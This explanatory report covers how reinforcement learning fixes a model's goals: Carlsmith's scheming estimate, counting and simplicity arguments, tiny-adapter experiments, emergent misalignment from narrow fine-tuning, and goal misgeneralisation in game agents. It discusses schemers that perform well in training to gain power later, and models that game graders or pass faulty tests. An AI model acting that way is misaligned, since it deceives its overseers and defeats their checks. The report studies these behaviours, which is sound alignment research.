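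More fundamentally, the comparison leaves out other motives that are equally general. Another reader observed that arithmetic also transfers widely and isn't reward-seeking. Wanting to do what the user asked also applies in every environment, and asking what the user would check is about as broad a habit as asking what a grader would check. More diversity may therefore favour general motives over collections of local drives without favouring reward-seeking over helpfulness. To separate those two, the reward would have to differ from what users want. *Physics of RL* proposes measuring its quantities in small language models before anyone relies on its predictions for large ones, which seems right.

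### Inferring a goal from behaviour

Seeing more of a model's behaviour would help, but behaviour can reveal only so much. Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring, from what an agent does, the reward it is trying to maximise. "Reward" here means the agent's own objective, which may differ from the reward its trainers used. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) shows that many rewards are consistent with an agent's policy, even when the policy and environment are fully known. One of them is always a reward of zero everywhere, because every policy is optimal under it.

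Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Take any reward $R$ for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ by action $a$, choose any function $\Phi$ of the state, and define

$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the factor by which the agent discounts each step into the future. Along any sequence of states, the added terms cancel in pairs, because what the agent gains on entering a state it loses on leaving it. What remains is $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the starting state. An agent with reward $R'$ therefore ranks policies exactly as one with reward $R$ does, in this environment and any other with the same states. The two rewards are different descriptions of the same goal.

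Other ambiguities matter more. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse and colleagues (2023) worked out which changes to a reward can't be detected from different kinds of data. Observing only an agent's best actions leaves more possibilities open than observing an agent that makes mistakes more often when they lose less reward, because the frequency of its mistakes shows how strongly it prefers the better action. Two rewards can also favor the same actions in one environment but different actions once the consequences of those actions change, as in the simple example of the swapped levers at the beginning of this report.

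All of this assumes that the agent pursues its goal competently. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped that assumption. They describe an agent as a reward and a planner that turns rewards into actions. An observer sees only the actions. If a coding model submits a program with a bug, it may want working code but lack the skill to write it, or it may be skilled and want the bug. Any behaviour fits a perfectly rational planner whose reward is for doing what the agent did. It also fits a perfectly anti-rational planner with the opposite reward, or a planner that ignores its reward and follows a fixed routine.

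Armstrong and Mindermann proved that each of these explanations, though it may seem contrived, is nearly as simple as any explanation can be, because it needs only a description of the behaviour plus a few fixed instructions. The true explanation is probably longer, since it also has to distinguish the agent's preferences from its mistakes. Preferring simple explanations therefore doesn't solve the problem, and an observer needs some assumptions about how the agent thinks. This result concerns explanations in general, so it doesn't show that a network trained by gradient descent is likely to be anti-rational. Examining the network itself could also rule out some of the candidates.

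The training process uses less information than such an observer has, because it responds only to the reward and not to the whole behaviour. Two models that behave visibly differently can therefore get the same reward.

### Counting goals

When reward doesn't distinguish between goals, one way to guess the prior is to count the goals of each kind. In his 2023 report *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined the argument that schemers are likely because almost any long-term goal would give a model a reason to perform well in training and gain power later, whereas a model that is helpful for its own sake needs a fairly specific goal. Carlsmith put some weight on a loose version of this argument. There seem to be many ways for training to produce a schemer, so he thought the possibility deserves to be taken seriously unless something in training works against it. He did not think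 one could count goals precisely and assign each the same probability. He estimated the chance of scheming at about 25% for advanced goal-directed models trained with standard methods.

The number of scheming goals matters only through their total probability. If there were a million scheming goals and one helpful goal, all equally likely, it would take about 20 bits of discriminating information to make the helpful goal as likely as all the scheming goals combined. But if pretraining gives the helpful goal a probability of 1 in 10 and the scheming goals a combined probability of 1 in 1,000, the helpful goal starts out 100 times as likely as all of them together. Dividing the scheming goals more finely doesn't change this ratio, because their total probability stays the same.

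Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, argued that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't generalise. Suppose a network has learned to label its training images correctly and now sees 1,000 new images, each of a cat or a dog. There are $2^{1000}$ ways to label the new images, all consistent with the training data, and only one is completely right. Counting would predict that the network does no better than chance, yet trained networks usually label most new images correctly. Belrose and Pope concluded that counting possible goals is equally uninformative. They also objected that counting treats a goal as an object in a slot inside the network, when talk of goals may just be a convenient summary of many behaviours.

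Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, replied that Belrose and Pope had counted the wrong things. Gradient descent chooses settings of a network's weights, and many more settings may produce a simple pattern of labels than produce any particular complicated one. Counting settings instead of patterns would then predict that networks generalise. This keeps counting usable as a method, but the question is no longer how many scheming goals there are. It is whether schemers occupy more of the space of weights than helpful models do, and nobody knows how to measure that for a large network. Belrose and Pope's example shows that a raw count of goals is useless as a prior, but not that schemers are unlikely.

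### Simplicity and the cost of describing a goal

The other common way to guess the prior is by simplicity. In *Risks from Learned Optimization*, Hubinger and colleagues argued that learning algorithms tend to favour compressed solutions, and that a program which searches for good actions is much shorter than a list of what to do in every situation. Wentworth went further. He thought one could probably rule out a spread of separate, situation-dependent drives, because they would take much more space to write down than explicit search with a simple objective. If so, training favours a unified goal over separate drives, and favours the simplest of the goals that fit.

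*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, a 2022 essay, objects that this confuses short programs with the programs that gradient descent finds. The shortest program for sorting a list may be one that shuffles it at random until it is in order, which is extremely slow. A neural network has an enormous number of weights, so it gains little by being short. But it has a fixed amount of computation for each token, and searching through possible actions uses up computation that could have gone into good rules of thumb. The essay grants that search could still do better in domains with few regularities to exploit, such as mazes that change every time.

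In the discussion that followed, Wentworth replied that by search he meant more than trying candidates one by one. He also counts breaking problems into parts and drawing analogies, which is how people mostly solve hard problems. Another reader argued that simple behaviours occupy more of the space of weights, so gradient descent will tend to find them even though it never measures description length. The essay's author gave the counterexample of a network that is a single square matrix. Almost every random matrix is as complex as a matrix can be, so the pressure towards short descriptions is practically zero in that case. The reader's argument therefore depends on the kind of network. It also concerns the complexity of the whole behaviour, and the goal may be only a small part of that.

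A motivation can be simpler to describe relative to the base model than from scratch. An ideal code describes a motivation of probability $P$ in $\log_2(1/P)$ bits, so one that the base model adopts once in a thousand attempts takes about ten bits. Specifying "help the user" from scratch would require defining a user, a request and what counts as help. A model trained on most of the internet already represents these concepts, so the description only needs to refer to them.

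If a model pursues a goal when a prompt describes it, the prompt's length in bits is a rough upper limit on the bits needed to specify that goal, given the model. A 20-token instruction takes 320 bits at 16 bits per token, which is about the figure if all tokens are equally likely, and 60 bits at the 3 bits per token that Ord assumed for pretraining. The ceiling of 320,000 bits on Schulman's mathematics run would be enough for a thousand such instructions at 16 bits per token.

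This is good evidence that RL rewards can carry enough information to specify a goal, but much weaker evidence that they specify the intended one, because "get a high score from the grader" has about as short a description. The difference in description length matters here, not the total. If one motivation takes ten bits to specify from the base model and another takes twelve, the first starts four times as likely, and two bits of evidence favouring the second would make them equally likely. In general theories of complexity, a difference this small would be meaningless, because the choice of programming language can change a description's length by more than two bits. Using the base model as the language removes that arbitrary choice. But nobody has a reliable way to measure these lengths in a real model, and a role that the model plays on request may not be a motivation that training can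 easily make permanent.

How easily training can give a model a particular goal also depends on how the network is organised. Carlsmith distinguishes clean from messy goal-directedness. In a clean system, a general ability to plan works on whatever goal is in a particular slot, so changing a few bits there would redirect all of the system's abilities. In a messy system, goals, habits, skills and patterns of attention are tangled together. People are somewhere in between, since they can plan for almost any task somebody gives them but spend much of the day acting on habit and impulse. To give a messy system a new goal, training would have to change many things at once, and each partial change might bring little benefit on its own.

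Messiness would also weaken the assumption that different motives perform equally well. Carlsmith imagines two equally able people applying for a job on a factory farm. Bob loves animals and wants the wages to donate to animal charities, while Fred enjoys the work itself. Bob tries as hard as he can, but he handles the animals more gently and the work distresses him, so Fred probably does the job better. If a network's values affect its performance in the same way, a model that merely goes along with its training would score slightly worse than one that likes the task. Its likelihood ratio would fall below 1, and each additional problem would lower its odds. Spies and people who work only for the money show that the handicap can be small. The effect also would not necessarily favour the developer's intentions, because a model that cares only about passing would be the least reluctant on problems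 with faulty tests.

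## Experiments with very small weight updates

Experiments can set an upper limit on how many bits it takes to turn a base model into a particular trained model, though nobody can calculate the exact number. The experimenter lets training adjust only a few numbers and sees how much it still achieves. If 100 numbers of 16 bits each are enough, anyone with the base model and the training code can rebuild the trained model from 1,600 bits, so training didn't need to add more than that to the weights.

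### Low-rank adapters

A layer of a language model takes a list of numbers $x$ and multiplies it by a grid of weights, the matrix $W$. With 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, one such matrix holds about 16.8 million weights, and full fine-tuning can change all of them. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves $W$ alone and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + \gamma BA.$$

Here $\gamma$ is a fixed scaling factor, $A$ has $r$ rows and 4,096 columns, and $B$ has 4,096 rows and $r$ columns. The number $r$ is the rank. At rank 1, $A$ is a single row $a$ and $B$ a single column $b$, which makes 8,192 numbers in all, and the layer's output becomes

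$$W'x = Wx + \gamma\,(a\cdot x)\,b.$$

The product $a\cdot x$ is a number that depends on how far the input $x$ points in the direction $a$. The adapter multiplies the direction $b$ by this number and adds the result to the output. Each additional rank adds another pair of directions. Training starts with $B$ at zero, so the model is initially identical to the base model, and gradient descent adjusts only $A$ and $B$.

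Thinking Machines compared adapters with full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning (RL), trying a range of step sizes for each. The first experiments trained Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and on MATH, which is harder. Even rank-1 adapters reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning, within the noise of the results. Thinking Machines chose Llama because the pretraining data of Alibaba's Qwen models had already improved their mathematics, which makes it harder to see what RL contributes. A larger experiment did use an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, on a bigger and generally harder dataset. Learning progressed almost identically at every rank and under full fine-tuning, and scores on unseen competition problems were similar. With both methods, the models learned to backtrack and check their own work.

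A rank-1 adapter on every matrix of Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million parameters. At 2 bits each, it can store 6 million bits, about 19 times Schulman's ceiling of 320,000 bits for the MATH run. The result is therefore consistent with the ceiling but doesn't test it closely, because a rank-1 adapter would have had enough capacity even if the rewards had carried ten times as much information. In supervised fine-tuning, where each example carries far more information, low-rank adapters did perform worse once the dataset exceeded their capacity.

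Two training methods can reach equal accuracy and still produce different networks. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found that LoRA and full fine-tuning leave weight matrices with very different structures.

### Thirteen trained numbers

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went far below rank 1. Their method, TinyLoRA, starts from the fact that any matrix breaks down into pairs of input and output directions, ranked by how strongly the matrix connects them. TinyLoRA keeps the two strongest pairs and lets training remix them in a few preset ways:

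$$W' = W + U S M V^{\top}, \qquad M = v_1P_1 + v_2P_2 + \dots$$

The matrices $V$ and $U$ hold the chosen input and output directions, $S$ holds their strengths, and $M$ remixes them. Each $P_i$ is a fixed random two-by-two matrix. Training adjusts only the numbers $v_i$, which many matrices across the network can share.

Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the 7,500 problems of GSM8K, with a reward for each exactly correct answer. Training a single number raised the model's accuracy by about 4 percentage points from 76%. Training 13 numbers raised it to 91%, and training 120 raised it to 95%. At 16 bits each, the 13 numbers take up 208 bits, or 26 bytes. The run made three passes through the problems with four attempts at each problem per pass, for a total of 90,000 attempts. Each reward carries at most one bit, so the rewards could have supplied at most 90,000 bits, more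 than 400 times the size of the update.

Some of that 15-point gain may have come from details of the test, such as the format in which the model had to give its answers. For a second set of runs, on harder problems, Morris and colleagues took the untrained model's scores from another team, which had measured 88.2% on GSM8K for the same model. From that baseline, 13 numbers add less than 4 points. The gains on harder tests are more impressive:

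| Trained numbers | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2% | 64.6% | 40.3% |
| 13 | 91.8% | 74.6% | 50.1% |
| 196 | 92.2% | 76.6% | 53.2% |
| All 7.6 billion | 91.7% | 78.2% | 55.2% |

Thirteen numbers thus achieve about two-thirds of the average improvement from full fine-tuning, and 196 achieve 87% of it.

An update of 208 bits is the size of a 13-token instruction at 16 bits per token. That is too small to hold much mathematics, so the model must already have had nearly all the knowledge it used. Morris and colleagues suggest that training may have changed only its style, for instance by making it write longer solutions. Their comparisons between models fit this explanation. Larger models needed fewer trained numbers to get within 5% of their best performance. Qwen models needed about a tenth as many as Llama models, perhaps because they had seen similar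 problems in pretraining, and Llama barely improved with fewer than five trained numbers. These results all concern mathematics, where longer solutions are known to help, so they may not carry over to other subjects.

Supervised fine-tuning did much worse with so few numbers. Trained on worked answers, the same model reached 83% with 13 numbers and 84% with 120, and it needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning. Morris and colleagues argue that this is because the model has to learn a demonstration's incidental wording along with its method, whereas in reinforcement learning, features that don't affect the reward vary at random between attempts, so their effects tend to cancel.

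### A guarantee from a short description

A short description can also help prove that a model has learned something general instead of memorising its training problems. Suppose somebody fixes a model in advance and tests it on $m$ randomly chosen problems. The chance that its measured accuracy exceeds its true accuracy by more than $t$ is at most $e^{-2mt^2}$. Training, however, searches through many models and may pick one that was merely lucky on those problems. At most $2^C$ models have a description of exactly $C$ bits, so the chance that any of them was that lucky is at most $2^C e^{-2mt^2}$. This is small once $t$ is slightly larger than

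$$\sqrt{\frac{C\ln 2}{2m}}.$$

The true accuracy is then very likely to be at least the measured accuracy minus this penalty.

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* describes how to get $C$ low enough. Reinforcement learning first trains a "teacher", Qwen3.5-4B with a rank-64 adapter. In on-policy distillation, a "student" with a TinyLoRA adapter then writes its own answers and learns to match the teacher's probability for each token. The student's adapter has 16 numbers at each of 249 places in the network, 3,984 in all. The last step rounds each number to one of five values and compresses the list. The finished updates range from 3,426 bits for programming to 7,987 bits for database queries, all under a kilobyte.

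The mathematics student has an update of 7,726 bits and was trained on 456,285 problems, which gives a penalty of 7.7 percentage points. Smaller allowances for the randomness of the model's answers and for measuring accuracy on a sample of only 4,096 problems bring the total to about 11 points. Across four subjects, the guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 points above the base model's accuracy and 6 to 11 points below the student's measured accuracy.

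Bridgewater's *Provable Generalization Bounds for RLVR at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026), an account by the investment firm that took part in the research, explains why an ordinary adapter is too large. With about 500,000 problems, keeping the penalty near 10 points requires an update of a few kilobytes, and the smallest standard LoRA adapter for this model is more than 500 times larger. Making the mathematics student's description 500 times as long would raise the penalty to 171 points, which would make the guarantee worthless.

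The guarantee applies only to new problems from the same source as the training problems, because the proof treats the training problems as random draws from that source. Anyone with problems and known answers from another source can test the model on them directly, and then the length of the model's description no longer matters. When the researchers did this, the student trained on mathematics had a guaranteed accuracy on general-knowledge questions 25.9 points above the base model's, while the one trained on database queries was 4 points below the base model on mathematics.

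This limit matters more for motives than for skills. Two motives that lead to the same answers on every problem from the training source get the same guarantee, even if they lead to opposite behaviour elsewhere. The guarantee also applies to reward, whatever the reward measures. If 1% of the training tests are faulty, the guarantee covers success on new tests, 1% of which are also faulty, and a model can meet it partly by passing the faulty ones.

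### The search behind a short update

An update can be short to write down and still take a very long search to find, like Wentworth's 50-bit password. The proof behind the accuracy guarantee counts only the description of the final model and allows any amount of searching. The teacher had a far larger adapter and learned from 102,400 attempts before the student's training began. Applying RL directly to the tiny adapter, without the teacher, lowered the guaranteed accuracy by 15% on average. Good settings of the 3,984 numbers existed either way, but RL alone was worse at finding them.

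Distillation corrects the student at every token, much as demonstrations do, yet with the same tiny adapter the student earned about 10% more training reward than a model trained with reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning may therefore have needed large updates mainly because the model had to imitate text it would not have written itself, whereas in distillation the student learns from its own answers.

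The search for the very smallest updates can be short. *How Low Can You Go* (Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues, 2026) repeated the TinyLoRA experiments in 2,098 training runs on ten models from four families. It compared the usual policy-gradient training with a gradient-free method, which chooses values for the trained numbers, counts how many problems the resulting model solves, and uses all the counts so far to choose the next values. With one to four trained numbers, the gradient-free method matched or beat policy gradient. On average across the models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, it passed policy gradient's final accuracy after about 2,000 attempts, while policy gradient used 101,000.

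Two thousand pass-or-fail results carry at most 2,000 bits, so these updates took little information to find, as well as little to describe. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, which could directly optimise accuracy when the model always picks its most likely token. The test measured that accuracy, and policy gradient can't optimise it. The researchers also limited the new method's search to the range that policy gradient could have covered. Guided trial and error gets harder as the number of settings grows. If each setting has only four possible values, four settings have 256 combinations and thirteen have about 67 million.

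### Changing a disposition through one direction

Small updates can change a model's general character as well as its test scores. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. In the 2025 paper *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Edward Turner and colleagues produced this effect with examples of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous recommendations about extreme sports, and found that a single rank-1 adapter was enough to cause it.

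A rank-1 adapter adds some multiple of one direction to a layer's output, so adding a direction without training any weights might have the same effect. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that models became broadly misaligned when a direction derived from a narrow task was added to their internal activity as they ran. The severity and stability of the effect varied substantially between models.

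*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on examples of a particular character changed how models responded in many different contexts but preserved their general capabilities. This is nearly the opposite of selecting coding models with accurate tests, where the selection is entirely for skill rather than motive.

"Rank 1" describes the shape of an update, and a rank-1 update can still contain a lot of information. On a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, a rank-1 adapter has 630 times as many numbers as the 13-number TinyLoRA update. It can also have a large effect. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), which questions whether emergent misalignment is robust, used the same minimal set-up with a scaling factor of 256, compared with 64 for its rank-32 adapters.

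A single direction also doesn't account for the whole change. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) studied a bias towards harmless tasks that appears when chat models predict a user's coin flip. On a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, rank-1 adapters trained on sports and financial advice removed about half of this bias, and rank-32 adapters removed far more. The training examples contained nothing about coin flips or users' preferences.

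Researchers disagree about whether different models become misaligned through the same direction. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) cites earlier work that found similar directions in separately fine-tuned models and changed the models' behaviour by intervening on those directions. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found no general direction that transfers between models. They could predict where bad behaviour would spread from the distance between a test question and the training examples in the base model's internal representation, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and misbehaviour. They conclude that the model generalises from its training examples to questions it represents similarly, rather than taking on an evil persona.

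The most detailed follow-up, *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026), supports a position in between. Drake and Eberstadt calculated a "persona direction" by subtracting a model's average internal activity during aligned answers from its average during misaligned ones, then added it to another model that had only its pretraining in common with the first. The second model gave misaligned answers 2.8% of the time, compared with about 1.1% with random directions. The effect is real but small, and Drake and Eberstadt conclude that models share the persona only in part.

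Drake and Eberstadt also varied the size of the update when fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on insecure code. The rate of misaligned answers to unrelated questions fell from 10.4% with a rank-1 adapter to 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64. Full fine-tuning produced about 0.3%. The model wrote insecure code more often at the highest rank than at the lowest, though the rate rose unevenly in between. Their explanation is that a small adapter has too little room for a solution specific to insecure code, so training finds a general disposition that already exists and happens to make such code more likely, whereas a larger adapter has room for the narrow solution.

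But small updates don't always spread more than large ones. Models with 7 and 14 billion parameters showed no peak at low rank, and fine-tuning the large model on bad medical advice made about 22% of its answers misaligned even when training could change every weight. Blocking one known direction also doesn't reliably prevent the spread. In a model trained on bad medical advice, pushing the model away from the persona direction during training raised the rate of misaligned answers from 24% to 50%.

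### Two readings of a small update

These results support the view that a small update works because the base model has already learned most of the behaviour. Thirteen numbers are too few to teach a model mathematics, and larger models, which have probably learned more in pretraining, need fewer trained numbers. Drake and Eberstadt also detected their persona direction before any post-training. If this view is right, a trained model's character depends heavily on what pretraining made easy to elicit.

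These experiments also suggest that training has little control over how the model changes outside mathematics. When 13 numbers determine the whole update, the values that work best for mathematics also determine any change in the model's honesty, tone or willingness to help. The reward selects the values, but the base weights and the random matrices $P_i$ determine their side effects. Repeating the training with different random matrices and comparing the models outside mathematics would show how much these side effects vary.

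The two views are compatible. If a base model contains ready-made dispositions, a short update can switch on a whole disposition at once. In the insecure-code experiment, the training examples contained only code, but the small adapters also changed the model's answers to questions unrelated to code.

It is less clear how much of this applies to ordinary training, which doesn't have to keep the update small. A small update that gets nearly full reward shows that a small change can be enough, but full fine-tuning may arrive at a different solution. Drake and Eberstadt warn against treating full fine-tuning as LoRA with a very high rank, because their fully fine-tuned models moved slightly away from the persona direction, which adapters trained on the same insecure code never did at any rank.

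A small update doesn't narrow down the model's motive either. Suppose the 13 numbers work by making the model write longer and more careful solutions. That would serve the goal of giving the user a correct answer just as well as the goal of getting a high score from the grader. The update is also large enough to contain a new goal, since 208 bits are easily enough to pick out a motivation that the base model already adopts occasionally. To find out which motive the model has, an experimenter must put it in situations where the motives lead to different behaviour.

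## Experiments in which training leaves the goal open

The simplest such experiment trains a model on data that two rules fit equally well, then tests it on cases where the rules give different answers. Repeating the training with different random seeds (numbers that set the computer's random choices) shows how much the outcome depends on chance.

### Equal scores from different rules

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and learned from the same examples. They differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of the small final layer that outputs the answer. On new examples of the same kind, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

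A second test used pairs of sentences such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". A model that has learned some grammar can tell that the second doesn't follow from the first, but one that only checks for reused words will classify it as following. On pairs with subject and object swapped, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% and averaged 19%. Guessing would have scored 50%, so most copies relied on the shortcut, though how much they did so depended on chance.

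The ordinary test showed almost no sign of this, because any two copies agreed on an average of 93.1% of its questions. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) cites later work which found that copies using grammar and copies using the shortcut occupy separate low-loss regions of weight space. Further training on similar data would therefore probably not turn one kind into the other.

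D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found the same problem in several fields, including medical imaging. Retraining a model with a new random seed left its ordinary test score about the same but changed its performance under new conditions. These models only classify things, so the experiments show that training can leave a rule undetermined, but they don't show the same for motives. Experiments on agents that choose where to go are more relevant to that question.

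### The coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents to play CoinRun, a platform game that rewards only reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents still dodged enemies and obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but pursues something other than what its training rewarded.

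An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it fairly often. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up study named after the game, found that a standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The standard agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at staying alive.

Langosco and colleagues then placed the coin at random in some of the training levels. Doing so in just 2% of levels made the agents pursue the coin much more reliably, and larger shares improved reliability further. If a coin-seeker always gets a randomly placed coin, and an agent that runs right gets it 55.5% of the time by accident, each coin collected in such a level favours coin-seeking by $\log_2(1/0.555)$, or 0.85 bits. The agents trained on 100,000 levels, so a 2% share is 2,000 levels, and a coin-seeker would supply about 1,700 bits in one pass through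 them. An ideal observer would need about 20 of those levels to raise the probability of coin-seeking from 0.1% to 99%.

A 2% dose therefore supplied far more information than an ideal learner would need, yet larger doses still helped. One likely reason is that the agent had little reward to gain by changing. At this dose, an agent that runs to the right misses the coin in 44.5% of the random levels, which is only 0.9% of all levels. The policy gradient responds to this small difference in average reward, so it pushes the agent only weakly to change.

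The network's inductive bias also affects how much the reward's position must vary in training for the agent to learn to pursue the reward itself. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough to make agents find coins anywhere. Langosco and colleagues ran a similar experiment in a maze, with cheese in the upper right corner as the reward. When they varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner, the agents kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large.

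Even when an agent clearly has the wrong goal, it can be hard to tell which wrong goal it has. The CoinRun agents' goal might have been to move right or to reach the wall at the end of the level. To find out, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. Agents reached it 114 times and carried on through it every time. But the training method also produces a second network, the critic, which predicts future reward. Its predictions were highest just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. So training on a single reward produced two networks with different substitutes for the coin, moving right for the agent and the wall for the critic.

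In another game, the agents had to collect keys to open chests, and only opening chests earned a reward. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, so an agent could do well by gathering every key it saw. When the researchers tested the agents with twice as many keys as chests, they still went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

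Whether an agent that always runs right has a goal or only a habit depends partly on how "goal" is defined. Langosco and colleagues propose comparing the probability of the agent's path if the agent were pursuing some goal with its probability if the agent were following fixed reactions. They tested this on artificial paths through a simple grid. The method gave a path that led efficiently to the wrong place a probability above 99.9% of being goal-directed, and a path that mostly wandered at random about 7%. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in complex environments.

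### What chance decides

In a second maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, apparently because colour influenced its choice more than shape did. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) investigated this by training more than 1,000 agents in a smaller maze. Within each experiment, the agents differed only in their seed, which set the network's starting weights and the training mazes.

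Most agents again preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but many preferred a green line to the gem. Neither a preference for shape nor a preference for yellow explains this, since the line's colour mattered and many agents chose a line that wasn't yellow. This is probably because the network receives each picture as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and yellow appears in both the red and green grids. An agent that has learned to find the yellow line in the green grid will also find a green line there. In mazes with plain black backgrounds, the agents split about evenly between a red line and a green one.

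The original choice between colour and shape left out the distinction that many of the networks used. A list of possible motives for a language model could likewise omit the actual one. Even the colour grids don't fully explain the agents' preferences, since an agent's preference between red and green lines accounted for only 56% of the variation in its preference between the gem and the red line.

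Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line and tested each one on 11 pairs of objects. Only one agent both navigated well and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A developer who trains a large model once can't tell from its reward whether the model is a typical result or a rare one like this agent.

### Goals learned one after another

A goal learned in one stage of training may persist through the next. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied this with agents that learned to find coloured shapes in mazes. They trained 12 agents with one goal object each, such as a red cross, then trained copies of each agent on eight possible second goals, which gave 108 agents in total. They then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 mazes for each pair. Some objects had colours or shapes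 that never appeared in training.

In these training runs, each maze contained only one object, so the reward never depended on choosing between two. The agents' choices between pairs of objects were still fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, similar to a chess player's rating. In about 90% of the pairs not used to calculate the scores, they correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. A consistent ranking like this is better evidence of a goal than one test with a moved coin, although it still only describes behaviour.

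Shape generally mattered more than colour, and crosses had the strongest influence. The agents also kept some of their preference for the first goal after training on the second. If the two goals shared a feature, the agents came to value that feature more, and the new feature gained less value than it otherwise would have. The order of the training stages could therefore change what the agents preferred.

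Brown and Young explain these results by modelling the agent's preferences with a few numbers that training adjusts. In a simplified version with invented figures, the agent reliably pursues an object once the values of its colour and shape add up to 10. Training on a red cross raises red and cross from 0 to 5 each. If the next goal is a black cross, its total starts at 5, so training adds 2.5 to black and 2.5 to cross. The agent now values cross at 7.5, red at 5 and black at 2.5, so it would choose a red cross over the black one it was most recently trained to find. If the training order were reversed, it would prefer the black cross. Either agent would do well on both training tasks.

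The value of red survives the second stage because no red objects appear in it, so valuing them never lowers the agent's reward. A preference left over from an earlier stage of language-model training could survive later RL for the same reason, if the later problems never bring it out. The comparison is limited because these agents are small networks trained from scratch. Each of the 108 training sequences also produced only one agent, so the difference between any two agents may be partly due to chance.

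### Selection among built-in policies

A language model already has many dispositions when RL begins, and researchers usually don't know how common each one is. Barzdukas and colleagues, whose theory of mixtures appeared earlier, avoided this problem by training known dispositions into the model first. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, on two invented characters' responses to multiple-choice science questions, each labelled A or B. Alice answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, while Bob does the reverse. Each response begins with the character's name. After fine-tuning, the model responded as Alice about half the time and as Bob otherwise.

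The researchers then used RL to train the model on questions labelled A, rewarding correct answers but not the use of a particular name. The model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy on A questions rose from 40% to 63%, while its accuracy on B questions fell from 40% to zero, even though the two sets differed only in their labels. The model could still do the questions, since the original Gemma had scored about 65% on the same kind of test. When the researchers trained on B questions instead, the model came to answer as Bob, and its accuracy on A questions fell to zero.

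They repeated the experiment with other models and other kinds of policy:

| Version | Accuracy on trained questions | Accuracy on other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, labelled questions | 40% → 63% | 40% → 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B, labelled questions | 46% → 92% | 44% → 0% |
| Wrong answers instead of refusals | 40% → 65% | 40% → 15% |
| Two different question sets, no labels | 17% → 34% | 37% → 0% |
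| Policies marked by language of reasoning | 38% → 87% | 55% → 11% |

In the last version, one policy reasoned in English and answered only A questions, and the other reasoned in Chinese and answered only B questions. RL on B questions rewarded only the final answer, but it raised the share of Chinese reasoning on A questions from 40% to 95%.

The reward on A questions completely separates Alice from Bob, who never answers them, but not from a policy that answers every question, which would earn just as much. The original Gemma answered every question, but fine-tuning had removed that behavior, and RL on A questions did not restore it. The failure on B questions therefore came from the starting mixture, and training on more A questions would not have selected for answering B questions.

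A larger experiment used six question labels and 20 policies, each of which answered only questions with its own set of three labels. The researchers trained on questions labeled A, D and F, and the policy that answered exactly those questions became dominant. Accuracy rose to about 60% on those three labels and fell to zero on the other three. Identifying one of 20 equally likely policies takes 4.3 bits, and an ideal observer could do it from one correct answer for each of the three trained labels.

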